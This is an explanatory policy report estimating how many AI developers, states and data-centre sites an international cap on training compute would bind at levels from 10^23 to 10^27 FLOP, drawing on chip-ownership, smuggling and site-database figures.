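# How many developers, states and facilities a cap on AI training compute would bind at different levels

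## Training compute, chips and what it means for a cap to bind

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. During training, the model is run over a large body of data while its parameters, the numbers that determine what it produces, are adjusted. Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for months. An international cap on training compute would forbid any new training run above a set number of operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them name a cap, and the caps range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference. The level a treaty chooses within that range largely determines whether it affects a few companies or a great many, and how many facilities would need monitoring.

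A cap is stricter than the best-known government rules so far. Under the EU AI Act, a developer whose model passes 10^25 operations must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep the model secure (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*), but it may still train the model. Developers could also train above a monitoring threshold in a treaty, but they would have to declare the run and accept scrutiny. Three of the four proposals with a cap include a lower threshold for monitoring or licensing, in each case at one hundredth of the cap.

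### Counting operations

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers that have decimal places. Totals run to more than twenty digits, so people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10^24 is a 1 followed by 24 zeros, or a trillion trillion. Raising the exponent by one multiplies the number by ten, so 10^26 is ten times 10^25. A computer that needed one day for 10^22 FLOP would need 100 days for 10^24 and about 274 years for 10^27. Values between powers of ten have a multiplier, so 3.8 × 10^25 is 38 trillion trillion.

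FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, measures how fast a machine works, while FLOP measures how much work it has done. (Some papers, including *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025), write the speed as FLOPS, with a capital S, which is easy to confuse with FLOP.) Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100, a chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s. One A100 running at that speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. A cap applies to total FLOP, so even a small cluster can exceed it if it runs for long enough.

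There is less agreement on which computation to count than on the unit. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from bulk data, partly because the later stages usually added only around 1% to it. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommend counting all computation that contributes directly to changing the parameters of the finished model. Their rule fits current practice better, because a cap on pre-training alone could now miss a lot of compute. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU AI Act was drafted, but the later stages, above all training models to reason, can now use a lot too.

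Merged models are harder to measure against a cap. If a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and combines them into one, the total could be counted as 10^26 FLOP or as 10^25. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, and they concede that a developer could hide operations this way. That loophole is probably tolerable for a reporting duty, but under a ban a determined developer would try it first.

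### From operations to chips

Inspectors can check chips but not individual FLOP. Because chips differ so much in computing power, they are usually counted in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it builds with Google, at roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. Each of those TPUs therefore counts as about 2.5 H100e.

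A cluster is a set of AI chips with network links fast enough for them to work on one job, and a facility is the site that houses one or more clusters. The US executive order on AI of October 2023, since revoked, counted a cluster as large if it could perform more than 10^20 operations per second and had network links above 100 gigabits per second, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Performing 10^20 operations per second takes about 100,000 H100 chips.

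Erben and colleagues give the formula that links chips to training compute:

training compute = number of chips × rated FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds

NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, but that figure assumes the chip skips values that are zero. Ordinary training doesn't do this, so the rated speed that applies to it is half as high, just under 10^15 FLOP/s. Training runs achieve only a share of the rated speed, called utilisation, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Erben and colleagues put utilisation between 20% and 60% for language models. At 40%, an H100 delivers about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s.

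They also report that leading training runs usually last two to four months. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one H100 performs about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP. Reaching 10^23 FLOP in that time therefore takes about 29 H100s, 10^24 takes about 290, 10^25 about 2,900, 10^26 about 29,000 and 10^27 about 290,000.

These figures shrink if training runs for longer or uses lower precision. Over a full year, the same chip does 3.65 times as much work. An H100's rated speed also doubles if it stores each number less precisely, in 8 bits instead of 16. In the table, useful speed is assumed to double too, but the real gain is likely to be smaller because developers generally keep some steps at higher precision.

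| Training compute | H100s, 16-bit, 100 days | H100s, 16-bit, one year | H100s, 8-bit, 100 days | H100s, 8-bit, one year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^22 FLOP | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 | 8 | 14 | 4 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 79 | 145 | 40 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 790 | 1,450 | 400 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 7,900 | 14,500 | 4,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 79,000 | 145,000 | 40,000 |

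Together, the two changes cut the number of chips about sevenfold, which is most of the difference between one level and the next one down. Erben and colleagues cite the view that runs are unlikely ever to exceed a year, so the one-year columns are a reasonable outer limit for commercial developers. Someone evading a treaty might accept a slower run.

Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,384 H100s, provides a check on the arithmetic. Erben and colleagues estimate its training compute by a second method, which needs no information about chips. They multiply the number of parameters in use by the number of training tokens (the fragments of text the model learns from), and then by six, because each parameter requires about two operations to process a token and about four more to work out the adjustments. This gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, Meta's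 cluster would need 67 days to do that much computation, which is well within the usual range. Erben and colleagues cite work in which the two methods differed by at most a factor of two.

The chip counts are similarly approximate. A run of 10^26 FLOP over 100 days takes 58,000 H100s at 20% utilisation and 19,000 at 60%. Published figures often assume more useful computation per chip than the table does. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has drafted a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, calculates in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. This implies about 10^15 useful FLOP/s from each chip, which is its full rated speed at 16 bits or half its rated speed at 8 bits. At the table's 16-bit rate, the same 16 chips would take five years.

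### Would exceed, could exceed, must be watched

The number of actors a cap affects may mean any of three numbers, which differ widely. Suppose a treaty sets the cap at 10^26 FLOP. A laboratory that had planned a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP must drop or shrink it. The cap binds that laboratory, which is therefore included in a count of bound developers.

A cloud company might have 100,000 H100e and rent them to businesses that run chatbots. It trains no models and loses nothing under the treaty, but it could exceed the cap in 100 days using fewer than a third of its chips. It is therefore a capable actor, meaning a firm or state with access to enough chips to exceed the cap, whether or not it intends to. A defence ministry with a cluster of the same size is also a capable actor, as is any customer that can afford to rent one.

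Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the best-resourced frontier developers, including Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories within Google and Meta, together have access to probably less than half of the world's AI computing power. A treaty body that monitored only companies known for training large models would therefore probably miss more than half of it.

The number of facilities to monitor is usually the largest of the counts, because it includes every site where a forbidden run could take place. If the cloud company spreads its chips evenly over four sites, each has 25,000, fewer than the 29,000 in the table, but each could still break the cap on its own in 116 days. Smaller sites matter too, because 7,900 chips could break the cap in a year, and a developer might also split one run between several sites. A monitor can't tell from the chips at a site what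 their owner plans to do with them, so showing that nobody has exceeded the cap requires accounting for innocent sites as well as suspect ones.

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any capacity sufficient to violate an agreement must be under control. Erben and colleagues, working from EU law, reach much the same view. Checking a declared run involves one developer and its records, but ruling out undeclared runs means first identifying everyone with access to large-scale computing.

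The number of sites on the list depends on the level. Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who estimated that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide drew more than 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 H100e, and that 10,000 to 30,000 drew more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100e. In 100 days at the table's 16-bit rate, 10,000 H100e perform 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP and 100 H100e perform 3.5 × 10^23. So as the level falls by a factor of 100, the number of candidate sites rises from hundreds, or a little over a thousand, to tens of thousands. Many of these sites have no AI chips, because the study covered data centres of every kind. Pilz and Heim also thought they had probably missed some of the large ones, particularly in China.

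At the highest cap levels, there might be fewer sites than capable actors, because one very large campus can house several tenants that each rent enough chips to exceed the cap. Inspectors could monitor facilities without being posted at every one. But even if they only sampled chips at random, they would need a complete list of chips to sample from.

It is harder to say which states a cap would bind, because the developer, the chip owner and the facility can each be in a different country. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that developers can get around controls on hardware by renting data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction. The treaty may therefore need the cooperation of states that have no developer near the cap.

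### Why compute is the measure

The people who draft these agreements would mostly rather limit what models can do than the compute used to train them. Scher and colleagues (2025) say so directly in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (the MIRI draft). But nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and by the time a test reveals a dangerous ability, the model already exists. A developer can calculate training compute beforehand from the chips and days it has set aside, and outsiders can check the figure, at least roughly, against cloud providers' billing records or a site's electricity use. Chips are also far harder to copy or hide than software and data, and one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN board.

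Outside checking is possible, but so far it mostly isn't done. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* examined the rules in three jurisdictions and found that all of them rely on developers' self-reported figures.

The weak point of a compute cap is the link between training compute and capability. The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" but still considers it the most suitable measure for now, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, and suspects that the true rate is faster. At a threefold annual fall, a run of 10^25 FLOP achieves after two years what once took 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Improvements made after pre-training weaken this link further. Heim and Koessler cite gains equivalent to multiplying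 training compute by 5 to 20.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). McCandlish concluded that a regulatory threshold at 10^26 alone can miss capable models. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN called this really bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute, and noted that the figure includes the stages after pre-training (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement covers only most of the models, so the very strongest may have used more. Nesov thinks the damage depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities turn out to need. That seems right, and it means the disclosure is stronger evidence against a high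 cap than against a low one.

Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, is closer to capability than compute is. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories use it to pace themselves. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss curve, but pointed out that loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A treaty based on loss would also be harder to verify, because an inspector can count chips and read a power meter but can learn a model's loss only by testing the model or trusting its developer.

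## Who owns the world's AI chips and where they are

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, or 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e), according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave an earlier count of over 15 million H100e on 8 January 2026, as reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Most of the gap is probably due to timing, since Epoch puts sales up to the end of September 2025 at about 16 million H100e, which means the last quarter added around 4 million.

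Some of these chips were not yet running. Chipmakers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and installation can take weeks or months after that. Epoch AI calculates that about 16 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025 if chips start running one quarter after they are sold, and about 12 million if they take two quarters. A treaty would still have to account for chips that are not yet running, because their owners could have them working before a 100-day training run ended.

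The stock tripled to 20 million H100e in 2025, a gain of about 13 million. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 the rate was roughly sixfold. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times as large as in 2025, they will add about 33 million H100e and bring the total to a little over 50 million by the end of the year. Shipments so far in 2026 make this extrapolation believable. The TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter alone equal a tenth of everything sold by the end of 2025.

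### The owners

Five US companies known as hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google owns about a quarter of the world total, mostly in its own TPUs, and that all Chinese companies together own just over 5%.

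| Owner, end of 2025 | H100e | Share of chips sold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 5 million | 25% |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 11% |
| Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together | 6.9 million | 35% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 3% |
| Chinese companies, legal purchases and Chinese-made chips | 1.1 million | just over 5% |
| Chinese buyers, smuggled chips | 0.66 million | 3% |
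| Everyone else | 2.6 million | 13% |

The figures for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, and for everyone else, are what remains after subtracting the other rows. CoreWeave is a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out AI chips, and xAI develops the Grok models. These two and the hyperscalers, seven US companies in all, hold about 78% of the total.

These figures cover chip owners, so they hardly include Anthropic and OpenAI, which rent nearly all the computing power they use. Sources can also define the owner of a site differently. Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner of the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) lists the same campus under Crusoe, which developed it. A treaty that put duties on "the owner" would need to specify which of these companies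 it meant.

Nobody publishes a register of chips, and Nvidia reports its revenue but seldom its unit sales, so Epoch estimates the number of chips from revenue. It divides Nvidia's revenue among chip types, using the company's remarks to investors, and then divides each type's revenue by a typical price. It converts the resulting counts to H100e by comparing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers with the H100's.

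Dividing the chips among buyers involves more judgement. Nvidia has said several times that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated how that half splits between them. Epoch AI checks these estimates against what each company spends on buildings and equipment. The analysts' figure of 11% for Meta would have meant that Nvidia's share of Meta's spending fell in 2025, just as Meta was rushing to build AI data centres, so Epoch raised it to about 13%. Epoch also assumes that Google and Amazon own all the chips they design, and it assigns every Huawei AI chip to China.

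The quality of the evidence varies widely by owner. CoreWeave discloses its electrical capacity every quarter and disclosed its year-end chip counts through 2024. Epoch AI's chip estimate for CoreWeave implies 2025 revenue of $4.9 billion, compared with actual revenue of $5.1 billion. For Oracle in 2024, Epoch relied on a single analyst firm's estimate. Errors can be large. In April 2026, Epoch found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category. Epoch says the correction lowered the total by about 1 million H100e, roughly as much as it attributes to all legal Chinese purchases and production.

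### Smuggled, rented and small holdings

China's share of just over 5% excludes chips that reached the country in breach of US export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The world total already includes these chips because somebody first bought them legally. Counting them as China's raises its share to about 9%, or to about 14% at the top of the range.

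Epoch estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing, about 280,000 H100e, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. Half of the 280,000 comes from one US indictment, which accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. Epoch also multiplied the number of black-market vendors in China by the volume each was likely to sell, which gave a median of 700,000.

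The agreement is encouraging, but both ranges are very wide, and the biggest unknown is how much smuggling gets caught. Epoch assumes between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25% based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Other estimates provide only a limited check because they are not fully independent. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100e. The ChinaTalk figure builds on the think tank's, and Epoch's Chinese-side model uses much of the think tank's method. Customs data is more independent. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

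The smuggling figures are useful for a treaty mainly as a measure of how many chips can go missing. The United States has tried to track these chips since 2022, with criminal penalties for diversion, and still appears to have missed several hundred thousand H100e. The low estimate, 290,000, is enough to reach 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. A run of that size is unlikely because, as far as anyone knows, the smuggled chips are scattered among many buyers. But evading a cap of 10^24 FLOP in the same time would take only 290 of them.

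Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which US rules generally allow. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is one of Oracle's cloud customers. The total amount rented is unknown. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, cloud providers don't publish it and don't appear to report it to the US government. Ownership figures count these chips as American, although Chinese developers use them for training.

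Apart from the hyperscalers, xAI and CoreWeave, smaller owners hold roughly a quarter of Nvidia's computing power, and Epoch AI knows of no full breakdown of their holdings. They include dozens of neoclouds and the projects Nvidia markets as "sovereign AI", which governments promote and companies usually own. These projects brought in 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, and Nvidia names Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as the main customers. An individual holding occasionally becomes public, such as the 120,000 H100e that Tesla disclosed to investors, but most of these owners have no reason to disclose anything.

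### Counting by country

Each country's share of the world's AI chips depends on whether chips are counted by where their owner is based or by where they are located. Chips in a US company's data centre in Malaysia count as American under the first method and Malaysian under the second.

| Method | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner's home country, chips sold by end of 2025 | at least 78% | just over 5%, or about 9% with smuggled chips |
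| Customs and production records since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
| Performance of known GPU clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| Power capacity of AI-oriented sites, with plans to 2030 | 73% | 5% |

The first row adds up the seven US companies named above, and the second and third come from Epoch's customs and cluster data. The last is from Xie and colleagues, who put the US share of power capacity at 67% in 2024. The US figures are fairly close together, but China's differ threefold, mostly because its share has been falling, so older data gives a higher number, and because information about Chinese sites is scarce. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch's cluster data, treats the Chinese entries as lower bounds. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind that data, shows China's share climbing to about 40% in early 2022 and then falling, but notes that the peak may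 be an artefact of limited coverage. The customs estimate, about 10%, is probably the best single figure, partly because it is close to what the ownership data gives once the smuggled chips are included.

American influence over AI chips extends beyond those located in the United States. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) examined 775 data-centre projects outside the country. US companies operate 18% of them, but these tend to be larger and account for 48% of total investment. Among AI projects, the US share of investment is 56%. If US companies also ran 56% of the chips that customs records place outside both the United States and China, which are 18% of the total, they would run about 82% of the world's AI computing power. This estimate crudely combines two datasets, but it is close to the 78% found by counting owners.

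In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu examine control over computing power at different levels, starting with the data centres on a country's territory and then the nationality of the companies that own them. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they counted 225 cloud regions, each a group of large, interconnected data centres whose capacity customers can rent. AI chips were present in 132 of these regions, spread over 33 countries. Of those countries, 24 had chips suitable for training models, and the other nine presumably had only chips meant for running finished models.

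Location matters because a state can apply its own law to the chips on its soil. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins examined this form of power earlier in *Compute North vs. Compute South*. A treaty that relied on such laws would need at least the 24 states, and probably more, because a count of public cloud regions leaves out private sites. These include the sites of Meta, which has no cloud business, and of any other company or ministry that keeps its chips for its own use.

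A country with a few hundred training chips also counts the same towards the 24 as one with a million, although the first could reach about 10^24 FLOP in 100 days and the second more than 10^27. Most of the 24 might therefore be irrelevant to a cap at the high levels. Xie and colleagues expect ten countries to have 93% of the power capacity of AI-oriented data centres by 2030. For a cap at the low levels, 24 is likely too small, because many chips sold for running models can also train small ones, though less efficiently.

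### What the databases of sites can show

The best-known list of GPU clusters is Epoch AI's database (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI). The database has over 500 entries, with estimates of each cluster's size, owner, location and chip type. Epoch AI estimates that it covered only 10–20% of the world's GPU cluster performance in March 2025, and has since stopped developing it in favour of a newer database.

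The coverage figure of 10% to 20% refers to computing power, and Epoch's list almost certainly includes a much smaller share of the world's clusters. Epoch found clusters by searching the web for terms such as "AI supercomputer", using a language model to pick out the systems that articles mentioned, and checking each one by hand. It added published rankings and the listings of companies that rent out GPUs. This method finds installations that somebody wanted to publicise, which are mostly large, and a firm that buys 300 chips rarely makes the news. Dividing 500 by 10% or 20%, which gives 5,000 or 2,500, therefore almost certainly underestimates the number of clusters.

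Some of the database's 500 entries are only plans, including a rumoured $200 billion Meta campus that Epoch AI rates as unlikely, and a campus built in several phases can take up several rows, so the total is not a count of working sites. Epoch removed the names of the Chinese clusters and rounded their sizes to one significant figure to protect its sources. The database gives a minimum number of large clusters and a rough idea of which countries and sectors have them. Epoch considers the overall distribution broadly representative. For medium and small sites, the database provides examples but no totals, and a site's absence is very weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

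The newer database starts from satellite images and building permits, which are harder to keep secret than chip purchases. Analysts look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, and estimate a building's power from the number and size of its fans. In September 2026 the database covered 86 sites with 44% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. By 3 December it covered 46%, with a range of 30% to 79%. Fewer than a hundred sites therefore appear to hold nearly half of the world's AI computing power, which should make a high cap easier to monitor.

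But only three of the 86 were Chinese, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*, and Epoch AI warns that many data centres below 100 megawatts are missing. At Abilene, each megawatt of computing equipment supports about 860 H100e. At that density, a site with 90 megawatts of equipment could hold around 77,000 H100e and perform nearly 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. So even for a cap at 10^26 FLOP, the most detailed public database would miss some sites that could exceed it.

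Xie and colleagues compiled a list of 9,946 data centres from public records and found specific evidence of AI use at 181. For most of the others there was no evidence either way, so the researchers used features such as power, cooling and equipment density to judge which were likely to be AI sites. They arrive at 391, including sites planned up to 2030. Their method looks for unusually dense and power-hungry buildings, so a few racks of AI chips in an ordinary data centre would not stand out.

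This is why *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of looking for data centres. Its example is a developer linking many separate clusters of 5,000 chips. Each cluster could fit into an existing data centre without attracting notice, and ten together could perform about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days if linking them did not slow the computation. Tracking from the factory works best for chips not yet sold. The 20 million H100e already delivered by the end of 2025 would have to be traced through sales records or, where those are missing, through the same kinds of search that have left current databases incomplete.

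### From the chip stock to the number of capable actors

The total stock of chips limits how many training runs could take place at once. A 100-day run at 10^27 FLOP needs 290,000 H100e, so the 15 million in Epoch's January figure could support about 52 such runs simultaneously. The same chips could support 5,200 runs at 10^25 FLOP and over 500,000 at 10^23.

| Training compute of each run | Simultaneous runs, 15 million H100e | Simultaneous runs, 20 million H100e | Most owners that could have enough chips |
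| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^27 FLOP | 52 | 69 | 22 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 520 | 690 | 160 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 5,200 | 6,900 | 1,500 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 52,000 | 69,000 | 15,000 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 520,000 | 690,000 | 150,000 |

The calculation assumes that every chip in the world is training models and that the chips can be grouped into clusters of exactly the right size. Many chips are used to answer users' questions or choose advertisements, and taking them all off that work would be wasteful. However, 8-bit training or longer runs would raise the numbers.

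The last column of the table accounts for who owns the chips. At the end of 2025, the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI held about 15.6 million of the 20 million H100e, and each had well over the 290,000 needed for a 100-day run at 10^27. The remaining 4.4 million could have supplied at most 15 more owners with 290,000 each, for a total of 22 owners capable of such a run.

The true number of qualifying owners was surely lower, because much of the remainder belonged to many buyers with far less than the 290,000 H100e needed to qualify. CoreWeave has cited an estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If so, those 15 companies had less than 850,000 H100e between them, enough for at most two to qualify. Chinese companies had about 1.8 million H100e, including smuggled chips. That could in principle be enough for six qualifying owners, but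 Epoch has not broken the figure down by company. Between seven and twelve qualifying owners in total seems likely.

At 10^23, the same reasoning gives almost no information about the number of owners. There would be 150,000, the maximum, only if the 4.4 million remaining chips were held in lots of 29, and nobody knows how they are distributed. There could be a few thousand such owners or tens of thousands. Data is worst on the small owners this estimate depends on, because their purchases are too small for analysts to follow and their sites are too small to recognise from above.

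Renting widens the gap further. The table counts Google as one owner, with 5 million H100e, but its cloud business could in principle rent 29 chips each to tens of thousands of customers at once. At $2 an hour for each chip, a typical price for an H100, renting 29 chips for 100 days, enough for a run at 10^23, would cost about $140,000, which a small company or a university department could afford. Renting matters much less at 10^27, where a customer needs 290,000 chips for 100 days. Few companies have that many to offer, and renting them would cost about $1.4 billion.

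## A cap at 10^27 FLOP: a handful of companies and very large sites

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023) proposes a cap of 10^27 FLOP, the top of the range that treaty proposals cover. He chose a level above that of any system trained at the time, and expects verification to involve only "a handful of large companies", mainly the firms that design and make AI chips, which would build the controls into their hardware (*How to not build AGI*). The ban would apply more widely. According to the book's *Appendixes*, the US government would first ask every company that is based in the United States, does business there or uses chips made there to stop any new run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The United States, China and any other country with advanced chip factories would then negotiate a treaty.

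Very few of the covered companies would have to change their plans. A training run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 290,000 H100e for 100 days, or 79,000 for a year.

### The five largest users of computing power

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five US developers had in December 2025, counting both owned and rented chips. SpaceXAI is the current name of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The last two columns of the table are based on the central estimates and the usual assumptions (16-bit training at 40% utilisation).

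| Developer | H100e, December 2025 | 90% range | Days to 10^27 FLOP, all chips | Days to 10^27 FLOP, one sixth of chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 17 | 100 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 18 | 110 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 24 | 146 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 29 | 174 |
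| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 47 | 282 |

Even at the low end of the ranges, each of the five had at least 550,000 H100e, nearly twice what a 100-day run needs. Together they had about 6.1 million, which is 31% of all AI chips sold by then, or 38% of those in operation if chips start running one quarter after sale.

The estimates are not equally reliable. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this to chips using Nvidia's sales mix. Epoch's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) checks the result against OpenAI's reported cloud spending, which gives 1.64 million H100e, very close to the main estimate. The figure for Anthropic rests largely on a memo that OpenAI, its competitor, wrote for investors. However, one Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100e, so a total above a million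 is plausible. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are so wide because Epoch had to judge how much of each company's computing power goes to its AI laboratory and how much to advertising, recommendations and, at Google, cloud customers.

### Why total computing power overstates readiness

A developer can't put all of these chips into one training run without shutting down everything else. OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 roughly evenly between R&D and serving its users. In 2024, according to Epoch AI, most of its R&D computing went to experiments and a smaller part to final training runs. If final runs took a third of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2025, or a sixth of its total, they would have had 290,000 H100e, almost exactly enough for one 100-day run at 10^27 FLOP. If the other four developers divided their chips the same way, they would have needed between 110 and 282 days for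 a run of that size.

Anthropic uses Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, and combining all three in one training run would be difficult. A company's total compute can therefore be several times that of the largest cluster it could train on.

But these limits are mostly commercial, and a developer determined to exceed the cap could cut back on experiments or on service to customers. The chips for a 10^27 run would cost about $1.4 billion to rent, while OpenAI has committed to spending around $50 billion on computing in 2026. All five developers also have many more chips than the table shows, because its figures are a year old. Epoch AI expected computing power at OpenAI and Anthropic to grow about fourfold during 2026. At that rate, OpenAI would end the year with around 7 million H100e and could complete a 10^27 run in 100 days with 4% of them. Anthropic's spending is consistent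 with that growth. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, compared with a reported $6.8 billion on cloud computing in all of 2025.

Control of computing power can also shift quickly. In 2026 SpaceXAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 site in Memphis, about 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic. That single contract gave Anthropic the use of enough chips for a 10^27 FLOP run, and a treaty body that checked only ownership records would have missed the transfer.

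### Whether any model has passed this level

No model has been publicly confirmed to exceed the cap. The largest training run that Epoch AI has identified is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, half the cap. Outsiders have guessed at higher figures for newer models. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong post, suggests that Anthropic's Mythos 5 probably took 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 may have too. The guess about Mythos 5 looks doubtful now that Anthropic has said most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, although Mythos 5 could be an exception.

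Developers have had reasons to train smaller models than their chips allowed. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's very large February 2025 model, disappointed many people. Josh You of Epoch AI said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. If scale alone had kept producing better results, one of these laboratories would very likely have announced a 10^27 FLOP run by now.

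The cap may therefore bind no developers today and is unlikely to bind many more than five, though public information doesn't show who plans a larger run. It would mainly restrict future models, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest run could use around 2.5 million H100 equivalents within two years.

The cap's reach also depends on which computation counts. Aguirre would add up all the computation behind a model's output, including the training of any other model that produced its training data. If a developer uses 7 × 10^26 FLOP to train a large model and then 4 × 10^26 to train a second model on the first one's answers, each run is below the cap, but the second model's total is at least 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP and Aguirre's rule would forbid it. Models trained partly on other models' output might therefore be closer to the limit than their published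 figures suggest. Aguirre would not count trial models that a laboratory trains and then discards.

### Other companies and China

Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave could also train models at this level, but it is less clear that the cap would bind them. Microsoft and Amazon develop their own models, and Epoch AI doesn't know how much computing power those projects have, only that it could be a lot. Oracle and CoreWeave mostly rent their chips to others.

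The best evidence for Chinese companies comes from individual sites. The largest Chinese site in Epoch AI's June 2026 data is Alibaba's at Zhangbei, which has about 130,000 H100e and would need 223 days to reach 10^27 FLOP. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, and would need 357 days. Neither site could reach the cap in a 100-day run, but both could exceed it within a year. Their owners may also have enough chips elsewhere to reach it sooner.

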